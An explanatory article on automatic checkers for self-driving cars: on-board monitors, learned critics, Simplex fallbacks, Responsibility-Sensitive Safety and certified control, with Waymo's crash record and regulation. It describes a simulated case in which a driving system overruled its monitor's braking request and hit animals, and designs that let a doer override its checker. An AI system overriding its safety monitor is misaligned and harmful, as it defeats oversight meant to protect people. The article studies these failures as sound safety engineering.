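# Machine Checkers for the Safety of AI Driving Systems

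## What is a machine checker for a self-driving car?

Software called the driving system steers, accelerates and brakes a self-driving car. In recent cars, much of this software consists of neural networks. A machine checker is another automatic system that judges whether the driving system behaves safely. Some checkers run in the car and can veto a manoeuvre before the car carries it out. Others grade recorded or simulated driving, and their results help a company or a regulator decide whether a new version of the software may carry passengers. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car subsidiary, uses checkers for all of these purposes, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

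### From sensor data to steering

A car is travelling at 40 km/h along a residential street. A van is stopped at the kerb ahead, and a pedestrian beside its front bumper, half hidden from the car, is about to step into the road.

Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) produce raw data many times a second. Perception software turns the data into a local model, the car's current picture of the road, objects and signals around it. For example, a good local model might include a van and a person next to it, along with the person's position and speed. Prediction software estimates where that person and other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning software then chooses a path and speed, and control software converts these into steering angle, throttle and brake pressure.

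Everything after perception depends on the car's local model of its surroundings. If the network that detects people misses a pedestrian, the planner will choose a path as if the pedestrian weren't there. Older control systems had less trouble with this. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that they read the state of their surroundings directly from sensors, whereas a self-driving car has to construct it with trained software.

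Engineers traditionally built these steps as separate modules. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes why many have moved away from that design. A module that scores well at detecting objects may still give the planner the wrong information, and passing results between modules discards detail that the sensors captured. An end-to-end model is a single trained network that turns sensor data into a planned path or control commands, so training can adjust every part of it to improve the driving. PilotNet, an early example from 2016, computed a steering angle directly from a camera image. Many later systems keep some internal structure, such as a list of objects or a map of occupied space, but train it together with the planner.

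Steering and throttle commands are hard to constrain, as Guan and colleagues note, but a checker can compare a planned path with the kerb, the lane and the pedestrian's likely position before the car follows it. Companies disagree about how far to merge the steps of driving into a single system. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads onboard software at Waymo, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Waymo's own model can also be trained end to end, but unlike those systems it also produces explicit representations of objects and road elements that other software can inspect, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025).

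### Why a trained network has no specification

Developers train a network on recorded driving rather than programming its behaviour line by line. They compare the path it produces with the one the human driver took and adjust its numerical weights to shrink the difference, over a very large number of examples. Guan and colleagues report that networks still learn mainly by this kind of imitation, though developers also use simulation with rewards and penalties. A known weakness of imitation is that recordings of good drivers contain few moments of trouble, so a network that strays slightly from what a human would have done can enter situations that its training hardly covered, and its errors then compound.

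Training a neural network produces a set of weights, with no document that states what the network should do in each case. For conventional safety-critical software, engineers write requirements first and reviewers check the code against them. Nobody can write the corresponding requirement for perception, because nobody has a definition, in pixels, of a pedestrian half hidden behind a van. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two attitudes to this problem. Under what they call the dependability perspective, strong assurance is out of reach because the network is opaque and tests can cover only a fraction of possible situations. Under the trustworthiness perspective, careful development, analysis and testing can provide some assurance in the network directly.

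Some dependability researchers put a checker around the network because it is much easier to describe an unsafe path than to specify how to find a good one. For example, a programmer can write the rule "Do not pass within a metre of a person at 40 km/h", and a colleague can review it.

Developers also restrict the situations that a driving system has to handle by designing it for a set of conditions called its operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) lists restrictions of geography, environment and time of day among these conditions. The glossary entry *operational design domain* gives the example of a feature that drives only on access-controlled freeways, in low-speed traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings. A car with that feature should never meet the pedestrian beside the van, but a self-driving taxi in a city has to be designed to handle her.

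### Where a checker can stand

A monitor is a checker that runs in the car while it drives. It has only a fraction of a second to work, but it can still affect the outcome. Waymo describes its on-board validation layer as a separate, AI-based system that tests every path the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop when a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

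A critic is a learned checker that grades recorded or simulated driving. It works too late to protect the pedestrian, but it has more time than a checker in the car, and the log records whether she stepped out. Waymo's Critic examines the millions of miles that the company's cars drive each week, and tens of billions of simulated miles, for problems ranging from traffic-law violations to uncomfortable braking. Developers can then rerun the scene with the pedestrian moving half a second earlier. In closed-loop simulation, the surrounding traffic reacts to the car, whereas in a replay it repeats its recorded movements whatever the car does.

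An approval decision covers a whole version of the software. It is usually based on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case for the taxi might include the claim that the taxi hits pedestrians who emerge from behind parked vehicles no more often than a competent human driver would. The argument would draw on the car's choice of speed and its braking, and the evidence would come from simulated runs, track tests and road records. If a critic graded the simulated runs, it becomes part of the evidence, so any doubt about the critic also casts doubt on the claim.

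Waymo says it deploys an improved driving system only after using its safety framework to confirm the absence of unreasonable risk. Regulators have adopted similar language. The law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the draft UN regulation on automated driving emphasised the safety case over any single performance threshold. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the rules in June 2026 and that they require automated vehicles to perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

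### Driving system, monitor and fallback

Engineers call the on-board arrangement the Simplex architecture or the doer/checker pattern. The computer scientist Lui Sha described it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other. The Boeing 777 is a precedent from aviation. According to *Certified Control* (2021), it runs a complex flight controller alongside a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747, and the secondary controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design.

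In a car, the driving system is the doer. It can be as complex as its developers like, and it comes with no guarantee. The fallback is the action or simpler controller that takes over when the monitor rejects a plan. Typically it performs a simple halt or another conventional manoeuvre, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains. On the street with the van, the arrangement works like this:

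1. The driving system proposes a path for the next few seconds, past the van at an unchanged 40 km/h.
2. The monitor projects the path onto a local model and calculates where the car and the pedestrian could be at each moment.
3. If the car could follow the path until the next check and still stop for her, the monitor lets the path through to the steering and brakes.
4. If it could not, the monitor blocks the path, and the fallback brakes the car in its lane.
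5. Once the car is safe and stable again, the monitor returns control to the driving system, a switch that *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) includes among the decision module's two actions.

*Certified Control* defines the recovery region as the set of states from which the fallback can always keep the system safe. Designers work out this region first, and the monitor switches to the fallback at its boundary. Suppose the brakes take effect 0.3 seconds after the monitor rejects the path, then slow the car by 6 metres per second every second. From 40 km/h, the car travels 3.3 metres before it starts to slow and another 10.3 metres before it stops, so the boundary is nearly 14 metres from the pedestrian. Rejecting the path at 20 metres prevents the collision, but if the monitor rejects it at 10 metres, the car still hits her at about 24 km/h, even though the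 monitor identified the danger correctly. Explicit rules for safe distance extend these calculations to other road users and manoeuvres.

With this pattern, engineers can avoid verifying the driving system only if the monitor and the fallback are correct. *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) states this condition explicitly. *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) offers a test for whether a design lets engineers skip that verification. Engineers assume that the doer knows the full design and tries to cause harm in the worst way possible, then ask whether it could succeed. If it could, the doer is safety-critical and needs the same rigour as the checker.

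Some designs fail the test because they let the driving system overrule the monitor, for instance by reporting that the shape beside the van is only a poster. A design can also fail, less obviously, if the monitor relies on the driving system's perception. Bloomfield and Rushby think traditional methods can produce a highly assured guard, but the guard simulates each proposed action against the local model. If that model comes from the driving system and leaves out the pedestrian, the guard will approve a path that hits her.

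A completely hidden pedestrian poses a further problem. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had crossed quickly from between two queued vehicles and reported minor injuries, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigator. Waymo said the car detected her as soon as she emerged and braked hard, The Robot Report relayed. The US vehicle safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the car had exercised appropriate caution before that, given the school, the hour and the children nearby, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026).

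A monitor that checked plans only against people already in the local model would accept 17 mph until the child appeared. To reject that speed sooner, it would have to account for people who might be hidden behind vehicles, and it would then slow the car beside many vehicles with nobody behind them.

### Missed hazards and false alarms

A monitor can fail in two ways. It can miss a hazard, either by approving a dangerous plan or by rejecting it too late for the fallback to help. It can also raise a false alarm, which means it intervenes or requires an intervention when the driving system is behaving safely. A monitor's coverage is the share of dangerous situations that it detects and resolves in time.

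Setting a monitor to miss fewer dangers also makes it brake needlessly more often. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a car passes 10,000 parked vans and a person steps into its path in ten cases. The monitor estimates the probability of this each time and brakes when the estimate exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at 50 percent, it might brake for six of the ten people and brake needlessly 20 times. At 5 percent, it might brake for nine and brake needlessly 400 times. From 20 metres away, a person about to cross looks much like a person waiting for a friend, so a lower threshold makes the car brake for more of both. Needless stops add up quickly because harmless cases vastly outnumber dangerous ones.

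Designers of monitors that follow fixed rules face the same choice. Koopman, Kane and Black describe a safety layer that leaves a larger buffer around obstacles to simplify its calculations. The car then takes longer routes and might not enter an alley only slightly wider than itself.

False alarms are also a safety problem. Basic automatic emergency braking is a simple monitor with a sensor, such as radar, and a fixed control law. Bloomfield and Rushby list the objections to relying on it: it can brake when the driving system was already planning to steer around the obstacle, it brakes harshly where an earlier, gentler slowdown would have been enough, and it can cause a rear-end collision. Frequent false alarms also tempt designers to let the driving system overrule the monitor, the flaw that Koopman, Kane and Black warn against.

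The trade-off holds for a given monitor with given sensors, and a better monitor can reduce both errors. But a more permissive checker is larger and more complex, and engineers have to build all of it to the higher standard. Lin and colleagues took a different approach, testing a monitor that sorts situations into zones on a simulated racing car steered by a neural network. In the green zone, the car is safe now and will also reach its next waypoint within the required limits. In the yellow zone, it has lost that longer-term guarantee but faces no imminent collision, so the monitor leaves the network in charge. The fallback intervenes only when the car is about to enter the red zone, where a violation is imminent. This design reduces needless interventions, but its guarantees assume a nearly accurate model of how the car moves.

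Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a layer between the driving system and the emergency brake. In their example, the driving system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, while the emergency brake would stop the car hard at the last moment. A trained safety layer with its own, simpler local model could detect an unclassified obstruction earlier and have the car change lanes as a precaution.

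### Learned, independent, assured

A checker can be learned, independent or assured, and these are separate properties. A learned checker gets its behaviour from training on data, while a conventional one follows rules that people wrote. An independent checker is unlikely to fail at the same time and for the same reason as the driving system. Its independence depends on how far the two share sensors, perception, training data and assumptions. An assured checker has evidence strong enough to justify a stated limit on how often it fails. The designs that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss differ in each of these properties.

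| Checker | Learned? | Independent? | Assured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking with its own simple sensor | No | Largely | Feasible within narrow conditions |
| Conventional guard that uses the driving system's local model | No | No | Feasible for its logic, not for a trained local model |
| Trained safety layer with its own local model | Yes | Partly, by design | Not to the dependability standard |

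The conditions in the first row can be very narrow. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph, and evidence gathered there would hardly apply to a pedestrian on a residential street.

It is harder to tell how independent Waymo's checkers are. The company calls its on-board validation layer independent, and says the Critic is needed to keep the driving system from ["grading its own homework"](#). Yet the driving system, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one network, the Waymo Foundation Model, and Waymo says this network's outputs include signals for validating paths. Engineers adapt the network separately for each role, which may lead the resulting models to make different mistakes, but a weakness in the shared network, such as poor recognition of people beside vans, could equally carry over to all of them. Waymo's two accounts give no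 figures for how often the checkers and the driving system fail together, and no upper limit on how often the validation layer fails.

Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable than those without. But they write that it is hard to demonstrate that a particular system benefits and to estimate by how much.

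## Why hand the checking to a machine?

There are several arguments that a car needs a checker and that people cannot do the checking alone, though engineers may struggle to measure how much a checker helps. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, a computer scientist who then led the Allen Institute for AI, made an early version of the case in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016). They proposed "AI Guardians", programs that oversee other AI systems and correct them when they stray from the law or from their programmers' guidelines. They argued that people need machine help with this because AI systems keep learning after their release, are opaque, and make many choices without human input.

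### The case for AI Guardians

The Etzionis give the example of a car that learns to break the speed limit by watching other drivers do it. In a companion article, *Keeping AI Legal* (2016), they conclude that certifying such a car once, before release, is not enough, because its behaviour can change afterwards. They propose putting a monitor in the car to "come along for the ride". It would continuously check the speed limit and the distance to other cars, which a passenger would tire of doing, and it would keep working when the car was empty.

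Waymo approves its software release by release, so testers can examine a version that stays fixed. But each new release needs a new safety assessment, which favours checks that a company can repeat without much human labour.

The Etzionis draw on Jenna Burrell of the University of California, Berkeley, who attributes the opacity of algorithms to secrecy, the public's lack of technical knowledge, or a scale at which even the programmers cannot follow them. A regulator can deal with secrecy by demanding disclosure and with a lack of knowledge by hiring experts. Only scale calls for a machine, but a learned checker could be as hard to follow as the driving system.

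The Etzionis' example of autonomy is automatic emergency braking, which stops a car without asking the driver. Drivers complained of false alarms, and of brakes that kept the car going straight when they tried to steer. The example is awkward for the Etzionis because emergency braking is itself a simple monitor, and the complaints describe hazards that a monitor can create. They later wrote, in *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2017), that the word "autonomous" is misleading for such cars, which have no moral agency. But their argument doesn't depend on the word, because the car still acts before anyone could approve the action.

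The Etzionis also ask who will guard the guardians. They say that humans should have the final say over both kinds of system, that each should have an off switch, and that the people who build and use the technology should answer for it. This makes somebody responsible for a faulty monitor, but it doesn't give that person a way to discover the fault before a crash.

### Why a driving checker is unlike a circuit breaker

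The Etzionis say a guardian does not need to be more intelligent than the system it oversees, as long as that system cannot outwit it. They compare the guardian to a household circuit breaker, which is quite reliable even though it is far simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects.

A basic circuit breaker responds only to the current in a wire and cuts the power if the current stays too high. A car cannot recognise a dangerous street from any single measurement. For a car travelling at 40 km/h, a child 12 metres ahead is an emergency, while an empty plastic bag is a minor nuisance. A monitor needs a local model of the street to tell them apart. Cutting the power also usually leaves a house safe, but a stopped car is not always safe.

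The analogy works fairly well for emergency braking that uses radar to measure the distance and closing speed of the vehicle ahead, but less well for a monitor that has to recognise a pedestrian half hidden by a van. Such a monitor probably needs its own perception network, which would also lack a specification.

### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

A company would need simulation and automatic grading less before release if it could prove its cars safe just by driving them. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, calculated how much driving that proof would take. They used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark.

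Let F be the probability of a death in any one mile, and assume that it is the same for every mile and that the miles are independent. The probability of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below F, testers need a death-free run so long that a car with rate F would achieve it only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

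When F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, n is about 3/F, a result known as the rule of three. If F is the American death rate per mile, n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A shorter clean record is weak evidence. A car as deadly as the average human-driven one would have a 34 percent chance of completing 100 million miles without a death. The 275 million miles is a minimum, and one death during the test would raise it to about 435 million. Kalra and Paddock calculated that testers would need 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a death rate 20 percent lower than the human rate. Injuries are much more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show a rate no worse than the human figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million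 miles.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The 275 million mile figure doesn't rely on it, but the objection does affect calculations for cars much safer than human drivers. One of Kalra and Paddock's formulas, applied to a car with 80 percent fewer deaths, gives only about 78 million miles. That cannot be right, because even a car with no deaths needs 275 million miles.

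Another objection is that the calculation ignores what engineers already knew about the car. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message on a mailing list for safety specialists, describes work on how much confidence driving adds to what they had before. The writer considers this approach more realistic, since nobody would develop a car without many precautions, but warns that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on the initial confidence.

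That initial confidence has to come from sources other than road miles. Kalra and Paddock suggest methods including simulation, mathematical modelling, scenario tests and pilot studies. Simulation on a useful scale requires software to decide whether each run was safe, so the statistical argument leads indirectly to machine checkers, though it gives no reason to trust any particular one.

The rule of three also applies to the checker. To show with 95 percent confidence that it fails in fewer than one dangerous situation in 1,000, engineers must see it handle about 3,000 such situations without a failure. They can stage or simulate most of these, which is far quicker than waiting for them on the road, but the result holds only if the test situations resemble the real ones.

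### What Waymo's crash record measures

Waymo has now driven almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Its analysis covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the whole distance, that is about 180 crashes instead of about 1,020. About three crashes caused a serious injury or a death, 95 percent fewer than the expected 58.

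These miles don't show whether Waymo's cars have a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers. The 275 million figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo, which doesn't report fatal crashes separately, says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo's researchers took the figures for human drivers from police records, gave more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most, and corrected for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction would still be roughly three-quarters. The method comes from peer-reviewed work, including Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles.

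The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent US body, also found that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, with 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind that people typically report to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). According to Carrier Management (2026), the study compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human miles, and the reduction ranged from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in another city. The study also counted crashes without injuries, so its figure and Waymo's 82 percent measure different things.

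Waymo's results also vary by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96 percent, but front-to-rear crashes fell by only 48 percent. Waymo's totals don't separate crashes in which its car was struck from those in which it struck another vehicle, so they cannot show whether needless braking contributed.

The miles also span many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that constant changes to the software and vehicles make firm conclusions difficult (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Waymo acknowledges that it pools data from different releases and replies that smaller groups would have less statistical power. In March 2026, Waymo said it was driving over 4 million miles a week. At 4 million, a single release would take about 16 months to cover 275 million miles, and Waymo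 would probably have replaced it by then.

A bigger limitation for the debate about checkers is that the record measures the combined effect of the driving system, the on-board validation layer, the sensors and the remote staff who advise the car. The analysis includes no comparison with the validation layer switched off. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, but the checkers could account for most of that difference or hardly any of it.

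Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, partly because three of them had entered an active construction closure. Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have changed the crash rate even if the analysis had covered freeways.

### The limits of human review

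In principle, people could do all of this checking, with a safety driver watching the road and reviewers studying the recordings afterwards. The first obstacle in the car is time. The monitor described earlier stopped a car from 40 km/h in nearly 14 metres. If a safety driver needs 1.5 seconds to notice the pedestrian and brake, the car travels almost 17 metres before it starts to slow, and needs 27 metres in all. A remote supervisor would also face the delay of the video link. Waymo's remote staff have a different job, which is to give the car additional information when it asks for help with an unusual situation.

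Human attention is another problem, and it gets worse as the driving system improves. At Waymo's reported rate, a car has an injury crash about once in 1.5 million miles. A safety driver who supervised such a car at 25 mph for 2,000 hours a year would encounter one about every 30 years. Situations that call for an intervention are more common, but the driver still spends most of the time waiting. People get worse at detecting rare events during a long watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

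Human supervisors can still be useful when a hazard develops slowly. After the California ban, Waymo continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. A person who is paying attention can see a construction closure several seconds ahead and take over.

Reviewers of recorded driving have time to think, but they have too much to watch. At 25 mph, 4 million miles amount to 160,000 hours of driving. Watching it once at normal speed would take 4,000 people a 40-hour week, and each would see only one camera view at a time. Watching ten billion simulated miles driven at the same speed would take 200,000 person-years.

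Reviewers who watch only a random sample of recordings can find common faults, such as stopping too far from the kerb, but a 1 percent sample will miss about 99 of every 100 rare events. Companies therefore need software to search the recordings, as Waymo does with its Critic. People can then examine the cases the software selects, and check a random sample of those it passed to estimate how often it misses something.

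The IIHS study shows where human judgement remains practical. Its researchers considered 736 crashes on public roads and judged that a person would probably have reported 22 percent of them to the police. A small team can read that many crash reports only because companies had already picked out the crashes from many millions of uneventful miles.

### Automatic, but not necessarily learned

Some automatic checking is necessary because there is too little time in the car, and there are too many recordings outside it, for people to do all the checking. Neither problem is a reason to prefer a trained network to a set of rules. The Etzionis suggested that researchers could either formalise laws and values, which would lead to a checker with explicit rules, or label examples of legal and ethical problems to train one.

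The better choice depends on what the checker has to judge. The Etzionis had their monitor check the speed limit and the distance to other cars, which takes little more than a map, a distance sensor and some arithmetic. A construction closure is harder to recognise, because cones, signs and parked trucks can mark it in many different arrangements. A monitor may need training to recognise the closure, but a programmer can write the rule that forbids the car to enter it.

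## How do checkers built from explicit rules work?

A rule-based checker compares a car's planned movements with limits written by people, such as a minimum distance to the car ahead. Engineers can prove that a car that respects such limits will not cause certain kinds of crash. But the proof concerns real distances and speeds, and the checker has only estimates from the car's perception software. Designers have tried several ways to keep the rules effective when those estimates are wrong.

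### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known set of rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) aimed for a car that never causes a crash and can cope with reasonable mistakes by others. They did not aim to rule out every crash because no car can do that. For example, a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing about a neighbour that swerves into it. Their goal comes from the duty of care in tort law, which obliges people to act carefully when they could harm someone.

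RSS turns this duty into five rules. A car must not run into the back of another, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where its view is limited, and it must avoid any crash it can avoid without causing a different one. Under the rule on limited views, a car passing a stopped van must allow for a person it cannot see. Mobileye's own guide, *responsibility sensitive safety*, gives the example of a crowded school drop-off zone.

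The rule about the car ahead has the simplest mathematics. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is:

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most that the rear car might accelerate during the response time.
- b_min is the weakest braking that the rear car will apply after that.
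- b_max is the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect from the front car.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car travels 10.25 metres during its response time and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the rear car needs a gap of 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres. The "two-second rule" for human drivers gives 40 metres at this speed.

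When the gap falls below d_min, RSS requires the rear car to make a "proper response". Its acceleration must not exceed a during the response time, and it must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car stops. If it stops, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that does this never hits the car in front. The car starts with a safe gap. The gap must become too small before any collision can happen, and at the moment it does, the proper response leaves just enough room to stop. Each dangerous period therefore ends without a crash, and the same argument applies to the next one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeated the proof in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion, and carried the result over to executable code.

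Vehicles also move sideways, so RSS defines a safe lateral distance. A situation counts as dangerous only if both the lateral and longitudinal distances are too small, according to *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026). A car can therefore drive alongside another in the next lane. The monitor calculates an acceleration limit for each nearby vehicle separately and applies the strictest, so it doesn't have to consider every combination of vehicles.

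The safe gap depends heavily on the chosen parameters. If the rear car can count on braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap in the example shrinks from 40.4 to 22 metres. If it has to allow for a front car that could stop instantly, the gap grows to 65.4 metres, and traffic could hardly flow. But if a front car brakes harder than b_max, the proof no longer applies. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because choosing them means deciding what drivers may reasonably expect of each other.

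The formula can also give an unsafe gap when the rear car can brake harder than the front one. Its derivation assumes the opposite, and *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving* points out that RSS doesn't cover this case. Suppose a car that can brake at 8 m/s² follows a loaded lorry that can manage only 4 m/s², both travelling at 20 m/s. With the other values unchanged, the formula gives a negative number, which RSS treats as a safe gap of zero. But if the lorry brakes while the car is still accelerating, the gap shrinks by nearly 1.9 metres before the car slows to the lorry's speed. If the car started any closer than that, it would hit the lorry.

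### When perception misjudges the gap

A better formula would not help with errors in perception. Suppose the two cars travelling at 20 m/s are really 38 metres apart, but the perception software reports 45. The monitor compares 45 with the required 40.4 and approves a plan to carry on, although the cars are already too close. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car responds at once, but only as strongly as the rules require, the rear car needs 2.4 metres more than it has to stop, and hits the front car at about 16 km/h. It might well respond later, because the monitor would still be overestimating the gap.

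If perception misses the front car altogether, the monitor has no gap to check. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) makes this criticism of RSS and argues that engineers have to evaluate separately whether perception detects every object that matters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat perception as a separate problem and propose that at least two independent sensing subsystems should be able to detect any object. They calculate that, with this redundancy, about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to support a target of one death in a billion hours. This estimate depends on the subsystems failing independently, which is hard to demonstrate.

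Another approach is to correct the perception software's output before the controller uses it. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) trained a second network to estimate, for each reading, the range of real situations that could have produced it. The controller then acts on the riskiest situation in that range. For example, if a reading of 45 metres could come from any gap between 37 and 53 metres, the car behaves as if the gap were 37.

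Miao and colleagues tested their correction on simulated cruise control in different weather, using 45 scenarios in which the uncorrected system had violated its safety limits. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them, and journeys took only 2.8 percent longer on average. They attribute the 12 failures to estimated ranges that did not always include the real situation. The correction is useful, but it is itself a learned component with no guarantee.

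A monitor that detects danger may not prevent a collision if the driving system can overrule it. *AutoAgent0* (2026) shows a simulated encounter with animals crossing the road, in which an RSS monitor requested braking. The car's software scored that request against the driving system's original plan and chose the original plan. The car braked later and still hit the animals. In another encounter, with a pedestrian in the lane, the same monitor prevented a collision. These two illustrations don't establish a failure rate, but the animal case is a clear example of the flaw that Koopman, Kane and Black warn against, in which a driving system can overrule its checker.

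### Certified control

A monitor that uses the driving system's local model inherits its mistakes, but one that builds its own may need perception software that is just as hard to verify. In *Certified Control*, Daniel Jackson of MIT and colleagues describe this as a conflict between three properties. A verifiable monitor is simple enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing. A tolerant monitor intervenes only when necessary, and a sensitive one prevents collisions across a wide range of ordinary conditions. Radar-based emergency braking is fairly simple but may act too late. RSS with the car's full perception system can be tolerant and sensitive, but that system is too complex to verify.

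Lidar beams reflect off snowflakes as well as vehicles, so a monitor that brakes for any nearby reflection will stop the car whenever it snows. A monitor that ignores scattered reflections may also miss a motorcycle that blocks less than a tenth of the view. Software that can distinguish snow from a motorcycle is more complicated, and engineers would have to verify all of it.

Jackson's team requires the driving system to submit a certificate with each proposed action. The certificate is a selection of sensor readings that show the action to be safe. The monitor only checks the certificate. This leaves the harder work to the driving system, because evidence is often much easier to check than to find, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one. In the full design, the sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the driving system can choose among them but cannot invent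 any.

The team's main example is a certificate for driving straight ahead:

1. The lidar sends out beams in horizontal rows and records a point wherever one hits something. Each point is evidence that nothing blocks the line between the sensor and that point.
2. The driving system removes points with few neighbours, which are probably snowflakes, and submits the rest.
3. The monitor checks that every submitted point is at least as far away as the car's stopping distance.
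4. It checks that the points span the lane from side to side and from top to bottom.
5. It checks that neighbouring points, and neighbouring rows, are no further apart than a fixed limit.
6. If the certificate passes every check, the car continues. Otherwise the monitor blocks the action.

The driving system cannot hide an obstacle by leaving out the points on it. Suppose the spacing limit is 20 centimetres in each direction, and a box 30 centimetres wide and tall stands within the stopping distance. At least one of the beams needed to fill the lane must hit the box. The certificate fails the distance check if the driving system includes that point, and fails the density check if it doesn't, because the missing point leaves a hole in the grid.

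The team proved by hand that the monitor's code performs these checks correctly. They also used Z3, an automated solver, to confirm the geometric argument for rows of up to 100 points. In tests on a one-tenth-scale racing car, the monitor let the car proceed through falling confetti, simulating snow. When the team altered the driving system to wrongly filter out plastic cables, simulating fallen branches, the monitor rejected the system's certificate.

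The monitor took 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that prepared the certificate. That ratio overstates how much less code engineers had to verify in this small experiment, because 2,064 of the 2,162 lines belong to two general-purpose libraries. But the driving system here used no machine learning. For a car that does, certificates should reduce the verification work far more.

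The guarantee covers only obstacles that exceed both the width and the height limit, so a tall, thin pole could go undetected. The monitor cannot tell a paper bag from a rock of the same size. Each certificate describes a single moment, so it can show that the lane is clear but not that a child will stay on the pavement. Finding the lane requires another certificate, based on camera images, and the team had not verified the code that checks it. A bug that prevents the driving system from producing good certificates would cause needless stops.

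Certified control also assumes that a driving system can produce a logical justification for its actions. Jackson and his colleagues acknowledge that this assumption suits end-to-end models poorly, because they may produce nothing that could serve as evidence.

### Correcting the commands of an end-to-end model

Engineers can apply explicit rules to the output of a learned planner. *SafetyNet* (2021), an early example, used a fallback layer to replace the planner's path if it left the road, crossed the predicted position of another road user or required impossible steering. In simulation, the layer reduced collisions by 95 percent and uncomfortable braking by 92 percent. It also made the car more cautious, which increased passive behaviour by 29.5 percent.

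*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applies rules even later, to the throttle, brake and steering commands. "Neuro-symbolic" means the design combines a neural network with explicit rules. The guard needs no training and leaves the network unchanged.

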